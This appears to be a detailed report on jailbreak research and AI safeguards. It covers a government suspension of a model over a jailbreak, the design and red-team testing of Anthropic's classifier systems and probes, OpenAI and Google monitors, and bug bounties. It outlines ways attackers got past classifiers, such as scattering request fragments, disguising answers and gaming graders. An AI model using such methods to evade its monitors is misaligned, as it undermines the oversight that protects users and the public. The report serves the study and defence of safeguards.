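The suspension is strong evidence that a jailbreak can force a commercial model off the market. Anthropic lost its main new product for more than two weeks while it was preparing to go public. No AI developer's voluntary policy had ever imposed a penalty like that. Developers using the model found automated work frozen partway through, and some companies switched to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. After seeing this, any AI company has a commercial reason to fund jailbreak research, whatever it thinks about the risk of misuse.

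The episode fits poorly with the rest of the case for jailbreak research. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, so it had passed the test that defenders of the research care about most, but the government stopped it anyway. Passing could not guarantee that a model would stay on sale, because officials weren't distinguishing universal jailbreaks from narrow ones. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. The warning follows from the fact that nobody yet knows how to build a model without narrow jailbreaks, even if it sounds self-interested.

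There is also no sign that the order prevented an attack. On the best available account, the bypass gave criminals nothing they could not get elsewhere, while the shutdown took a useful tool away from defenders. More than 100 security specialists and executives made that complaint in an open letter to the government. They may have underestimated the harm that Mythos-level hacking could do in the wrong hands, but Amazon's researchers had not obtained that capability.

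### What the new classifier cost users

The classifier Anthropic added for the model's return blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company admits that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish a figure for the increase. Flagged requests still go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Security workers were already joking about the filters' sensitivity on launch day. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so the fallback may have affected up to one in twenty.

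In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that these burdens fall on the wrong people. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so their staff get a weaker assistant for everyday defensive work, while attackers can use foreign or open-weight models instead. Her argument is strong for the kind of flaws in the Amazon research, but weaker for anything that only Mythos can do, because attackers have no substitute for that yet.

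Anthropic loosened the cyber safeguards on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, will see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the change as an answer to a major complaint from developers, one of whom said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Some of the reduction came from more accurate classifiers, and some came from a change of policy. Anthropic now lets everyone use the model to look for flaws in source code, but it still sends penetration testing and exploit writing to a weaker model. Less than three months after the government suspended Fable 5 over a bypass that mostly found flaws, Anthropic was offering flaw-finding to the general public in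 a more capable model. Anthropic says the safeguards still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, another of its recent models.

### What Anthropic promised the government

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised designated government agencies more early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. The agencies will get both the model and its safeguards, so they can test them with Anthropic's technical staff before general release. The company will also tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response, and provide computing power for joint research. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks.

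The promises set no pass mark and give the government no formal veto. They also extend existing work, since Anthropic had cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years and had involved it in testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. More testing might not have prevented the June dispute, which was about how to judge a weakness that someone found afterwards. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the suspension. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined both the original and the new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong.

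The government also influenced OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model to a small group of trusted partners, although no jailbreak had been publicly reported. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but objected to its becoming normal practice. An official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first.

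## How the deployed classifiers work and where they came from

In its current policy, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, whose design Sharma and colleagues published in early 2025. Content filters already existed, and Anthropic says the new part of its own was how it produced the training examples.

### From written rules to training examples

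The process starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English that sorts subjects into harmful and harmless. Sharma and colleagues published the one they used for chemical weapons. The harmful subjects are acquiring, producing and spreading the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless ones range from household products to school chemistry, and include crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as forging an ID. The classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content, and it did this less well when the researchers left out examples of unrelated crimes.

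A helpful-only model, which Anthropic trained to answer everything, then writes requests on these subjects and answers them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers don't need real conversations about nerve agents, and they can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating more text.

Attackers seldom ask directly, so the researchers make altered copies of these examples. They translate some, paraphrase others, change the system prompt or rewrite the text in the style of known jailbreaks, and sometimes combine these changes. They do the same to harmless examples so the classifier can't learn to block all translated text.

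Attacks generated by a model were less useful than one might expect. The model drafted the outline of a long conversation and then filled it in. Many of these conversations got past the target's refusals without getting an answer to the harmful question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. So the team began keeping only attacks whose answers overlapped with those of an unguarded model. These attacks and the harmless conversations added to balance them made up less than 2% of the training examples. The team left both out of its chemical-weapons classifiers because the harmless conversations came too close to the forbidden subjects.

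The harmless half of the constitution mattered more. Adding it improved the detection of attacks by more than 40% because developers limit how many innocent requests a classifier may block. A classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons work can stay under that limit only by blocking fewer requests of all kinds, including attacks.

### Checking the request and the answer

The first generation used two classifiers. The input classifier is a language model that reads the whole request and completes a sentence stating whether the request is harmful. It also blocks attempts to set up a code for communicating, whatever its purpose.

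The output classifier has a harder job, because a chatbot's answer appears bit by bit and users don't want to wait for a check at the end. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Sharma and colleagues trained it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{NTP}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

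Here $t_{1:T}$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $y$ is 1 if the answer as a whole is harmful and 0 otherwise. Each term in the sum penalises a wrong estimate after the first $T'$ tokens. The term before the sum rewards the classifier for still predicting ordinary text well, which stabilises training. $\lambda$ sets how much this reward counts.

When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. It can't take back what the user has already read, so a late detection is partly a failure. A single high score is enough to end a real answer, so during training the researchers gradually replaced the estimate at each token with the highest estimate so far. In 117 of 10,000 test attacks, the answer had already revealed something harmful before the output classifier stopped it.

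### The automated test

The researchers wrote ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them with combinations of attack techniques, producing about 10,000 jailbreak prompts. They kept only the prompts that worked on a helpful-only model, which does not refuse harmful requests.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only its refusal training to protect it, 86% of these attacks succeeded. With the classifiers, 4.4% succeeded. The result is more impressive because the standard for success was fairly low. An answer counted if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in a typical unguarded answer, with a minimum of two. No single disguise worked on all ten questions.

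The classifiers' drawbacks looked moderate. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when prompted to act as a classifier, did worse than these classifiers on robustness, refusals and computing costs, even with 32 worked examples in its prompt.

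The classifiers blocked chemistry questions more often than those averages suggest. They blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that the model already refused. They also wrongly flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones had too little chemistry knowledge.

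The test included 5,681 attacks with disguises that the researchers had kept out of the training data, so it partly measured how well the classifiers handled unfamiliar attacks. But the set of attacks was fixed, so nobody could change an attack after seeing it blocked. The team also used its jailbreak collection to choose the blocking thresholds, which probably made the results look slightly better. The 86% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary jailbreaks work. On a sample of prompts that people had written during Anthropic's 2024 bug bounty, refusal training alone let about 14% succeed. An input classifier cut that to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%.

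### Why separate checks failed

Anthropic put classifiers of this kind on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, three months after one participant in a public demo found a universal jailbreak for an earlier version of the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, describes a more general problem that further testing exposed.

In one kind of attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a large amount of innocent material and has the model put them together. The input classifier finds nothing wrong with any single part. In another, the user gets the model to disguise its answer so that it looks innocent without the request. Attackers can combine the two. Each classifier examined only one side of the conversation, although the meaning depended on both. These attacks also made the model's answers worse, but the amount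 varied so much that Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find versions that degraded the answers less.

The researchers replaced the separate request and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It reads the request, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, with the request still in view. It needed no special training, because the researchers used the same kind of classifier they had been using for requests and had it continue into the answer. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair, because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

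### How much the counts prove

To compare designs, Anthropic paid people to attack each one and counted the high-risk weaknesses they found. A weakness counted as high-risk if it let attackers get answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk weaknesses | Attack queries | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
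|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says that the exchange classifier cut successful attempts by more than half, which matches the rates. But those rates are based on only thirteen weaknesses for the old pair and two for the exchange classifier. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the old pair, its share of the queries would have been expected to turn up three or four of the fifteen weaknesses, and it would have had two or fewer by chance about a quarter of the time. For the final system, which had one weakness, the same calculation gives about a 15% chance of one or fewer.

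The three newer designs all read the request and the answer together, so their results can reasonably be combined. They had eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, compared with thirteen in 695,000 for the old pair. A gap that large in their favour would arise by chance about one time in twenty. This is decent evidence that reading the request and answer together helps, but the counts give almost no indication of which newer design is strongest.

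The calculation also treats every query as equivalent, although Anthropic changed the test conditions for the cascade and the final system. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes, raised the top reward to $35,000 and stopped charging queries against participants' credits. Free queries could lower the rate by encouraging people to send more, while better guidance and larger rewards could raise it. The totals don't show which effect was larger.

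The time attackers needed is also weak evidence that the new design is better. Four of the thirteen weaknesses in the old pair of classifiers let attackers get answers to all eight questions at half the detail, and these took an average of 27 hours to find by the participants' own estimates. The exchange classifier had one such weakness, which took 100 hours. The best reason to think the new design is better is that it can read something the old classifiers couldn't.

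The results also depend on who is attacking. No bounty participant found a jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that made the model answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Checking everything cheaply

The exchange classifier used a lot of computing power because it fully checked every exchange, although hardly any are dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it, which checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger one for a decision. Wrongly flagging a harmless exchange uses some extra computing time but doesn't block the request, so the researchers could set the smaller classifier to flag exchanges even on weak signs of danger. It passed on about 10% of traffic.

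If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses about a third of that. The smaller one runs on every exchange and averages about 0.33 units, while the larger one runs on a tenth of exchanges and averages 0.10. The smaller classifier therefore accounts for about 77% of the 0.43 total.

The full redesign cut costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier accounted for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the rounded prices above suggest. Most of the remaining cost came from the small model that read everything, so improving the larger classifier further would have saved little.

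### Reading the model's own activity

The cheapest possible first stage would use calculations that the main model has already done. As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers and for every token. The answer depends on these numbers, and the system normally throws them away. A linear probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight and adds up the results:

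$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

In this formula $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues compare the computation needed for a probe and for a separate classifier, using Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. Running a probe on the activations of the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

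The simplest version of the probe raised too many false alarms, because one odd word could produce a high score. The researchers therefore averaged the raw score over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

They also had to deal with a problem in the labels. Each training conversation has one label for the whole exchange, but many harmful conversations begin innocently. Ordinary training would punish the probe for giving the innocent opening a low score. The researchers instead weighted the penalty at each token by

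$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. With $\tau = 1$, the value they used, a token with a raw score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a raw score of −3. The probe can therefore give an innocent opening a low score at almost no cost. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation is very costly, as it should be, because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

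The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose attempts were not in the training data. It let roughly 1.4% of the attacks succeed, almost matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than that classifier did. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

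Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its answers. That is plausible, but the test measured how many recorded attacks the probe caught. It didn't show how hard the probe would be to fool deliberately.

### The final system

The finished system runs the probe on everything. When the score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

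$$z_{final} = 0.55\,z_{probe} + 0.45\,z_{classifier}$$

Anthropic trialed this system alongside its existing safeguards for a month from 1 December 2025, on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for a closer look, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. The system therefore did not flag more than 99% of the exchanges the probe sent on.

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk weakness, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. This is a good result, though the system faced fewer attempts than any of the other three designs, and the weakness took less time to find than the exchange classifier's universal jailbreak.

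Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38 percentage points from the 2025 test. On real traffic, Anthropic's own version of the old classifier pair had refused 0.073%, so the drop from the system actually running was about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

The reduction in computing is much larger and much better established. The final system uses about 3.5% as much computing as the old pair of classifiers, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4. At that cost, a company would save little by dropping its classifiers, which Amodei had worried companies would do.

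### OpenAI and Google

Before Anthropic published its cascade, OpenAI was already using a two-stage system, which it built for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and then reused for GPT-5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a fast classifier that detects only whether an exchange is about biology. If it is, a second model, which reasons before it answers, determines which category of biological risk the exchange falls into and whether the user may see it. The system checks users' messages, results from outside tools, and the final answer.

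The fast classifier caught 96% of the biology conversations in its test, and 74% of the conversations it flagged were about biology. The reasoning monitor had a harder test, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of it. It caught 84% of the dangerous exchanges, and about 65% of those it flagged were dangerous. If these rates carried over to the same set of conversations, the two stages together would catch about four dangerous exchanges in five. OpenAI accepted more false positives to catch more of the dangerous exchanges. The model's own training adds another layer of protection by making it give safe answers to most such requests.

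Anthropic's first stage checks for harm, while OpenAI's checks whether the subject is biology. To get past OpenAI's first stage, an attacker has to make a biology question look as though it isn't about biology, which is harder than making it look harmless. The drawback is that every student with a biology question also triggers the next monitor, which takes more compute to run.

OpenAI later extended its safeguards to hacking. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added its activation classifiers and improved the system's coverage of universal jailbreaks that its automated red teaming had found. For GPT-6 Astra, it trained the model itself to resist jailbreaks better, including over longer tasks, and tested whether the safeguards still stopped the jailbreaks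 found in earlier rounds. Anthropic's published work has focused mostly on the classifiers around the model.

Google (2026) describes a similar arrangement in more general terms, with safety filters outside the model adding to its safety training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one part in more detail, the use of probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose cyberattacks partly because these requests are hard to detect, since they look very much like requests from people defending their systems and somewhat like ordinary programming.

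The probes took little compute to run and worked well on conversations like those in their training data. Probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, a serious weakness in a model that people use to read whole codebases. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists hacking as one of four areas of possible severe harm.

### Where the parts came from

The paper by Sharma and colleagues cites fifty works, about a third of which deal with finding or testing attacks. A citation may be only a courtesy, so it is more useful to look at how the researchers say they used each work.

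The clearest influence of attack research was on the decision to build classifiers. The usual remedy in 2024 was to collect successful attacks and train the model to refuse them. Sharma and colleagues point out that universal jailbreaks still worked on models trained this way, citing the automated attack by Zou and colleagues and "many-shot jailbreaking", which relies on very long prompts and came from Anthropic's own researchers. In their early experiments, a model that had learned to refuse an attack in prose did not reliably refuse it in computer code. They say these limits led them to try classifiers. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who had argued in 2024 that filtering a model's answers would stop many of the jailbreaks then in use.

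The filter itself came from work on content moderation. In 2023, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI published a system for detecting unwanted content, also trained partly on synthetic examples. The same year, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that checks both prompts and answers, and Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails. Companies wanted these tools to keep unwanted content out of their products, and would have wanted them even without jailbreak research. Anthropic added the written rules, which it adapted from Constitutional AI, its earlier method for training models to follow a list of principles.

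The influence of outside attack papers is easiest to trace in the automated test. For their test prompts, Sharma and colleagues followed the approach of h4rm3l, a system by Doumbouya and colleagues for building complicated jailbreaks out of simple parts. Some parts came from published work, including many-shot jailbreaking and two benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and others came from Anthropic's own attacks on its prototypes. The paper is much less specific about which jailbreak styles went into the training data, because the team withheld some details for security. Published attacks helped shape the test, and probably the training data too.

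Perez and colleagues introduced the method of having one model write attacks on another in 2022, before Ethan Perez became one of the senior researchers on Anthropic's classifiers. The method contributed little to the first generation of training data. Anthropic seems to have built its grading system in-house. One model lists the key points in several unguarded answers, and another counts how many of them a jailbroken answer contains. StrongREJECT had already argued for judging whether an answer is useful, but Sharma and colleagues cite it as a source of attacks.

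Much of the 2026 redesign came from attacks on Anthropic's own classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks because red teamers had got past them. The new design had a precedent in a 2024 paper on blocking help with bomb-making, which proposed a classifier that reads the whole transcript. Three of its authors, including Sharma and Perez, also worked on the first Constitutional Classifiers. Another Anthropic paper from 2024 studied how to block a new jailbreak after seeing a few examples of it. Anthropic listed a version of that method among the protections for Claude Opus 4. In that version, Anthropic generates synthetic jailbreaks that resemble a newly discovered one and trains a new classifier on them.

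Linear probes save the most computation, and they draw least on jailbreak research. They date to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, who used them to study what a neural network's inner layers represent. The formula most similar to Anthropic's weighting formula is in a 2025 paper by McKenzie and colleagues on detecting high-stakes conversations. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge OpenAI's two-stage system as earlier work on checking traffic in steps.

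Outsiders also contributed in ways that citations don't show. Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute attacked prototypes of the first-generation classifiers. Sharma and colleagues thank several people for comments, including Rando, who wanted fewer jailbreak papers, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris, who had planned for the case where models aren't robust.

Sharma and colleagues trained versions of their classifiers with different numbers of disguises in the training data, and the versions with more disguises generally resisted attacks better. But they counted translation and paraphrase as disguises along with the jailbreak styles. The published results don't separate the two, so they don't show how well a classifier would have done without the jailbreak styles.

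## What bug bounties and red-teaming contests contributed

Companies can seek out jailbreaks instead of waiting for academics to publish them. Since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to attack their safeguards, and contest organisers have invited thousands of people to attack models from many companies at once. If attacking models helps protect them, the benefit should be easiest to see here, because the attackers report directly to the people who maintain the safeguards. Anthropic has published a good deal about how it used the reports, and OpenAI much less.

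### Anthropic's first classifier bounty

Anthropic was already paying invited researchers to find safety problems in its released models. In August 2024, it announced a more ambitious programme in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, offering up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak and giving participants early access to safeguards it had not yet deployed.

The programme received 800 applications, and Anthropic invited 405 people, including university professors, professional red teamers and some motivated newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The task was to find one method that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by prototype classifiers, answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points for detail as an unguarded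 model's answer. Anthropic explained to participants how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which answers had passed and let them try once more.

Nobody succeeded in two months. Of the 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six questions that met the required standard. When Sharma and colleagues instead required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had acceptable answers to more than five.

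Sharma and colleagues' central estimate of the time participants spent on this effort is 4,720 hours, based on usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports. The usual figure, "over 3,000 hours", is the bottom of their range. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour, which made the test cheap for the company. That is poor pay for people with these skills, so others with more to gain might try harder.

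The prototype was also harder to break because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial chatbot. Anthropic then tested a more practical version on a sample of the bounty's prompts. The improved classifiers let through fewer attacks than the prototype had, and wrongly refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. This is weaker evidence than the bounty itself, because the attackers had targeted the old system and couldn't adapt to the new one.

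Participants also exposed problems Anthropic hadn't asked about. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be caused by a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. Among the most serious reports, most of the successes came from exploiting the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length. Probably in response, Anthropic's next automated test required a grader to confirm that an answer addressed the original harmful question.

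Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much protection the classifiers gave. They treated a weapons project as a chain of steps and assumed, from their best participant's record, that an attacker would get a detailed answer at 60% of the steps and a partial one at the rest. The chance of getting detailed answers throughout a ten-step project would then be 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. They offer this only as an illustration. The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, but only four reports got past the hardest question, while more than thirty got past the easiest. An attacker who mostly needed answers like the easy ones would do far better.

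### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic then ran a public demo from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which anyone could try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by newer classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues report 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Four people cleared all eight levels, all of them on the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and that another's method was borderline, because it needed parts of the answer fed in and changes for several questions. The other two used methods that didn't carry over from question to question. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, including prizes for the two who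 hadn't won an advertised one.

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic describes the 339 people as those who got past the classifiers on the first question, so the figure leaves out anyone who tried and failed to do so. Four out of 339 is therefore the success rate among people who had already shown some ability.

Anthropic points out two ways in which the demo was easier than real misuse. First, an automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a would-be weapon maker could find out only by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult. Participants needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback to pass the sixth question. Second, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In ordinary use, it could have investigated accounts that kept setting off the classifiers and patched any weakness it noticed.

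The demo's short length also made its results harder to interpret. The claim that the system held out for five of the seven days is less impressive than it sounds, because the four winners each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even someone who worked ten hours a day from the start would have finished on the fourth day at the earliest. The demo closed just as people were beginning to succeed, and nobody knows how many more would have succeeded in a second week.

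The grader was also imperfect. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question, although most people resubmitted. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of the results. A bigger limitation is that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. Successful answers earned about 70% of the points an unguarded model earned, and the pass mark was about 63%. Jailbreaks may make answers worse, or participants may just have had no reason to improve an answer that had already passed.

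The demo also tested a different system from the one Anthropic later deployed. The demo covered chemical weapons, while the first classifiers on Claude Opus 4 covered only biological ones.

### What Anthropic did with the attacks

After the demo, Anthropic promised to apply what it had learned to later versions. The best evidence that it could do so is an experiment in its safeguards report. The company took about 16,000 prompts that red teamers had written, split them by date, retrained a classifier on model-written variations of the earlier attacks, and tested it on the later ones. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

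Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. False positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably fix this.

The experiment is good evidence that reports from outsiders can improve a classifier quickly. But the earlier and later attacks came from the same programme, and probably from many of the same people reusing their favourite techniques. An attacker with a new idea would be harder to stop, and Anthropic found in related research that the method helps less against unfamiliar attacks.

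The company also tested the classifiers it was about to put on Opus 4 against attacks from the first bounty, and the new classifiers stopped more of them than the prototype had. A company can use such a test to avoid deploying a worse safeguard, though the test doesn't change the safeguard by itself.

In May 2025 Anthropic ran another invite-only bounty to test an updated version of the classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on CBRN topics (Anthropic, 2025). The programme closed on 18 May, and four days later the company launched Opus 4 and moved the participants on to it. That left enough time to retrain a classifier but little time to redesign one.

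Anthropic says that this bounty and other red teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had identified effective remedies for all of them. It doesn't identify the jailbreaks or say which remedies it had installed by launch. Withholding those details is understandable for weaknesses in a live system, but it leaves outsiders relying on the company's word.

The bounty also helped Anthropic satisfy its own rules for releasing Opus 4. In its report on activating those protections, the company counts the bounty towards four of the seven criteria for protecting a model from misuse: defence in depth, red teaming, monitoring and protection for models that partner companies serve. Anthropic wanted a continuing programme partly because a rise in successful reports would be a sign that the classifiers were weakening.

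Bug bounties only work if skilled people take part. Anthropic set rewards between $1,500 and $26,000 and reasoned that a skilled attacker who succeeded after 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. But in the demo, total prizes came to about $15 for each hour participants spent, including those who failed. Anthropic acknowledged that the programme would be less effective if a universal jailbreak were worth more elsewhere, and hired specialist firms to watch for black-market sales.

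Attackers' findings had their largest effect on the design of the classifiers. In later rounds, red teamers exposed a weakness that retraining alone could not have fixed, which led to the 2026 redesign.

Government testers may have contributed as much as the bounties did. Anthropic says that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several versions of the classifiers before release, on models including Opus 4 and 4.1, and that the results helped it strengthen its tools. Unlike the entrants in a public contest, these testers were small groups of specialists who worked with the company over a long period. Some of the research that improved the classifiers was therefore neither published nor prompted by a prize.

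### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI opened its first bounty for universal biology jailbreaks on 17 July 2025, the day it launched ChatGPT agent. It has since run three more versions.

| Opened | Model | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten biology and chemistry questions, without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
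| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex Desktop app | Five biology questions, without setting off moderation | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | A fixed set of biology questions, with no closing date | $50,000 |

The rules have stayed much the same. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required participants to find a single prompt that would get all ten questions answered from a fresh chat. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI chose participants with experience in red teaming, security or chemical and biological risk. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition about moderation, which made the test more realistic because a real attacker also needs to avoid notice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions a universal jailbreak had to work on to five.

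In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced these temporary campaigns with a continuing private programme and doubled the reward. After 27 July, the programme covered only GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it would tell its researchers about any later change, so outsiders may not know which model the programme covers now. OpenAI gave no reason for the higher reward, but universal jailbreaks may have become harder to find, or too few skilled people may have been applying.

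OpenAI had already deployed ChatGPT agent when it invited applications for that model's bounty, and testing began 12 days later. It also released GPT-5 before opening that model's bounty. Neither bounty could have influenced the decision to release the model it tested, though the findings might have improved the safeguards on those models afterwards, and on later models.

Outsiders cannot check whether these programs helped prevent misuse. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It stops participants from disclosing these, but it does not stop OpenAI from publishing its own summary. Anthropic places similar restrictions on its participants and has still published how many reports it received, how much it paid and how far the best attackers got.

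OpenAI credited internal and external red teaming, but not bounties, with improving its safeguards against hacking. Its biology bounties don't cover hacking, so this omission is only weak evidence that they achieved nothing. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against its hacking safeguards. If it does the same for biology, those jailbreaks may well include some from bounty reports, but it hasn't confirmed this.

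OpenAI's other bounties mostly exclude jailbreaks. In March 2026, the company launched a public programme for safety problems such as hijacked agents and leaked data, but kept jailbreaks for its private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026). Early payments were small. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that six reports had been rewarded and that the recent average payment was $250, the minimum. Its author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but noted that outsiders couldn't rule out stinginess.

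*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an exceptional critical security flaw in OpenAI's systems can now earn up to $172,000, more than three times the top reward for a universal biology jailbreak. The two aren't quite comparable, since a flaw in a company's servers can expose every customer's data at once. But the difference in rewards matters to a skilled person deciding which kind of flaw to look for.

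### Contests open to the public

Large public contests started before the classifier bounties. In August 2023, organisers at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, let more than 2,000 people attack chatbots from eight companies, with White House support. Participants had 50 minutes each and could choose among tasks such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number or state something false. The contest was a good way to show the public that chatbots could fail, but the sessions were too short to reveal much about universal jailbreaks of a guarded model, which took the winners of Anthropic's demo about 60 times as long to find.

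In the spring of 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models over a month. The prizes totalled $171,800, or less than ten cents an attempt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and some of the models were not yet public.

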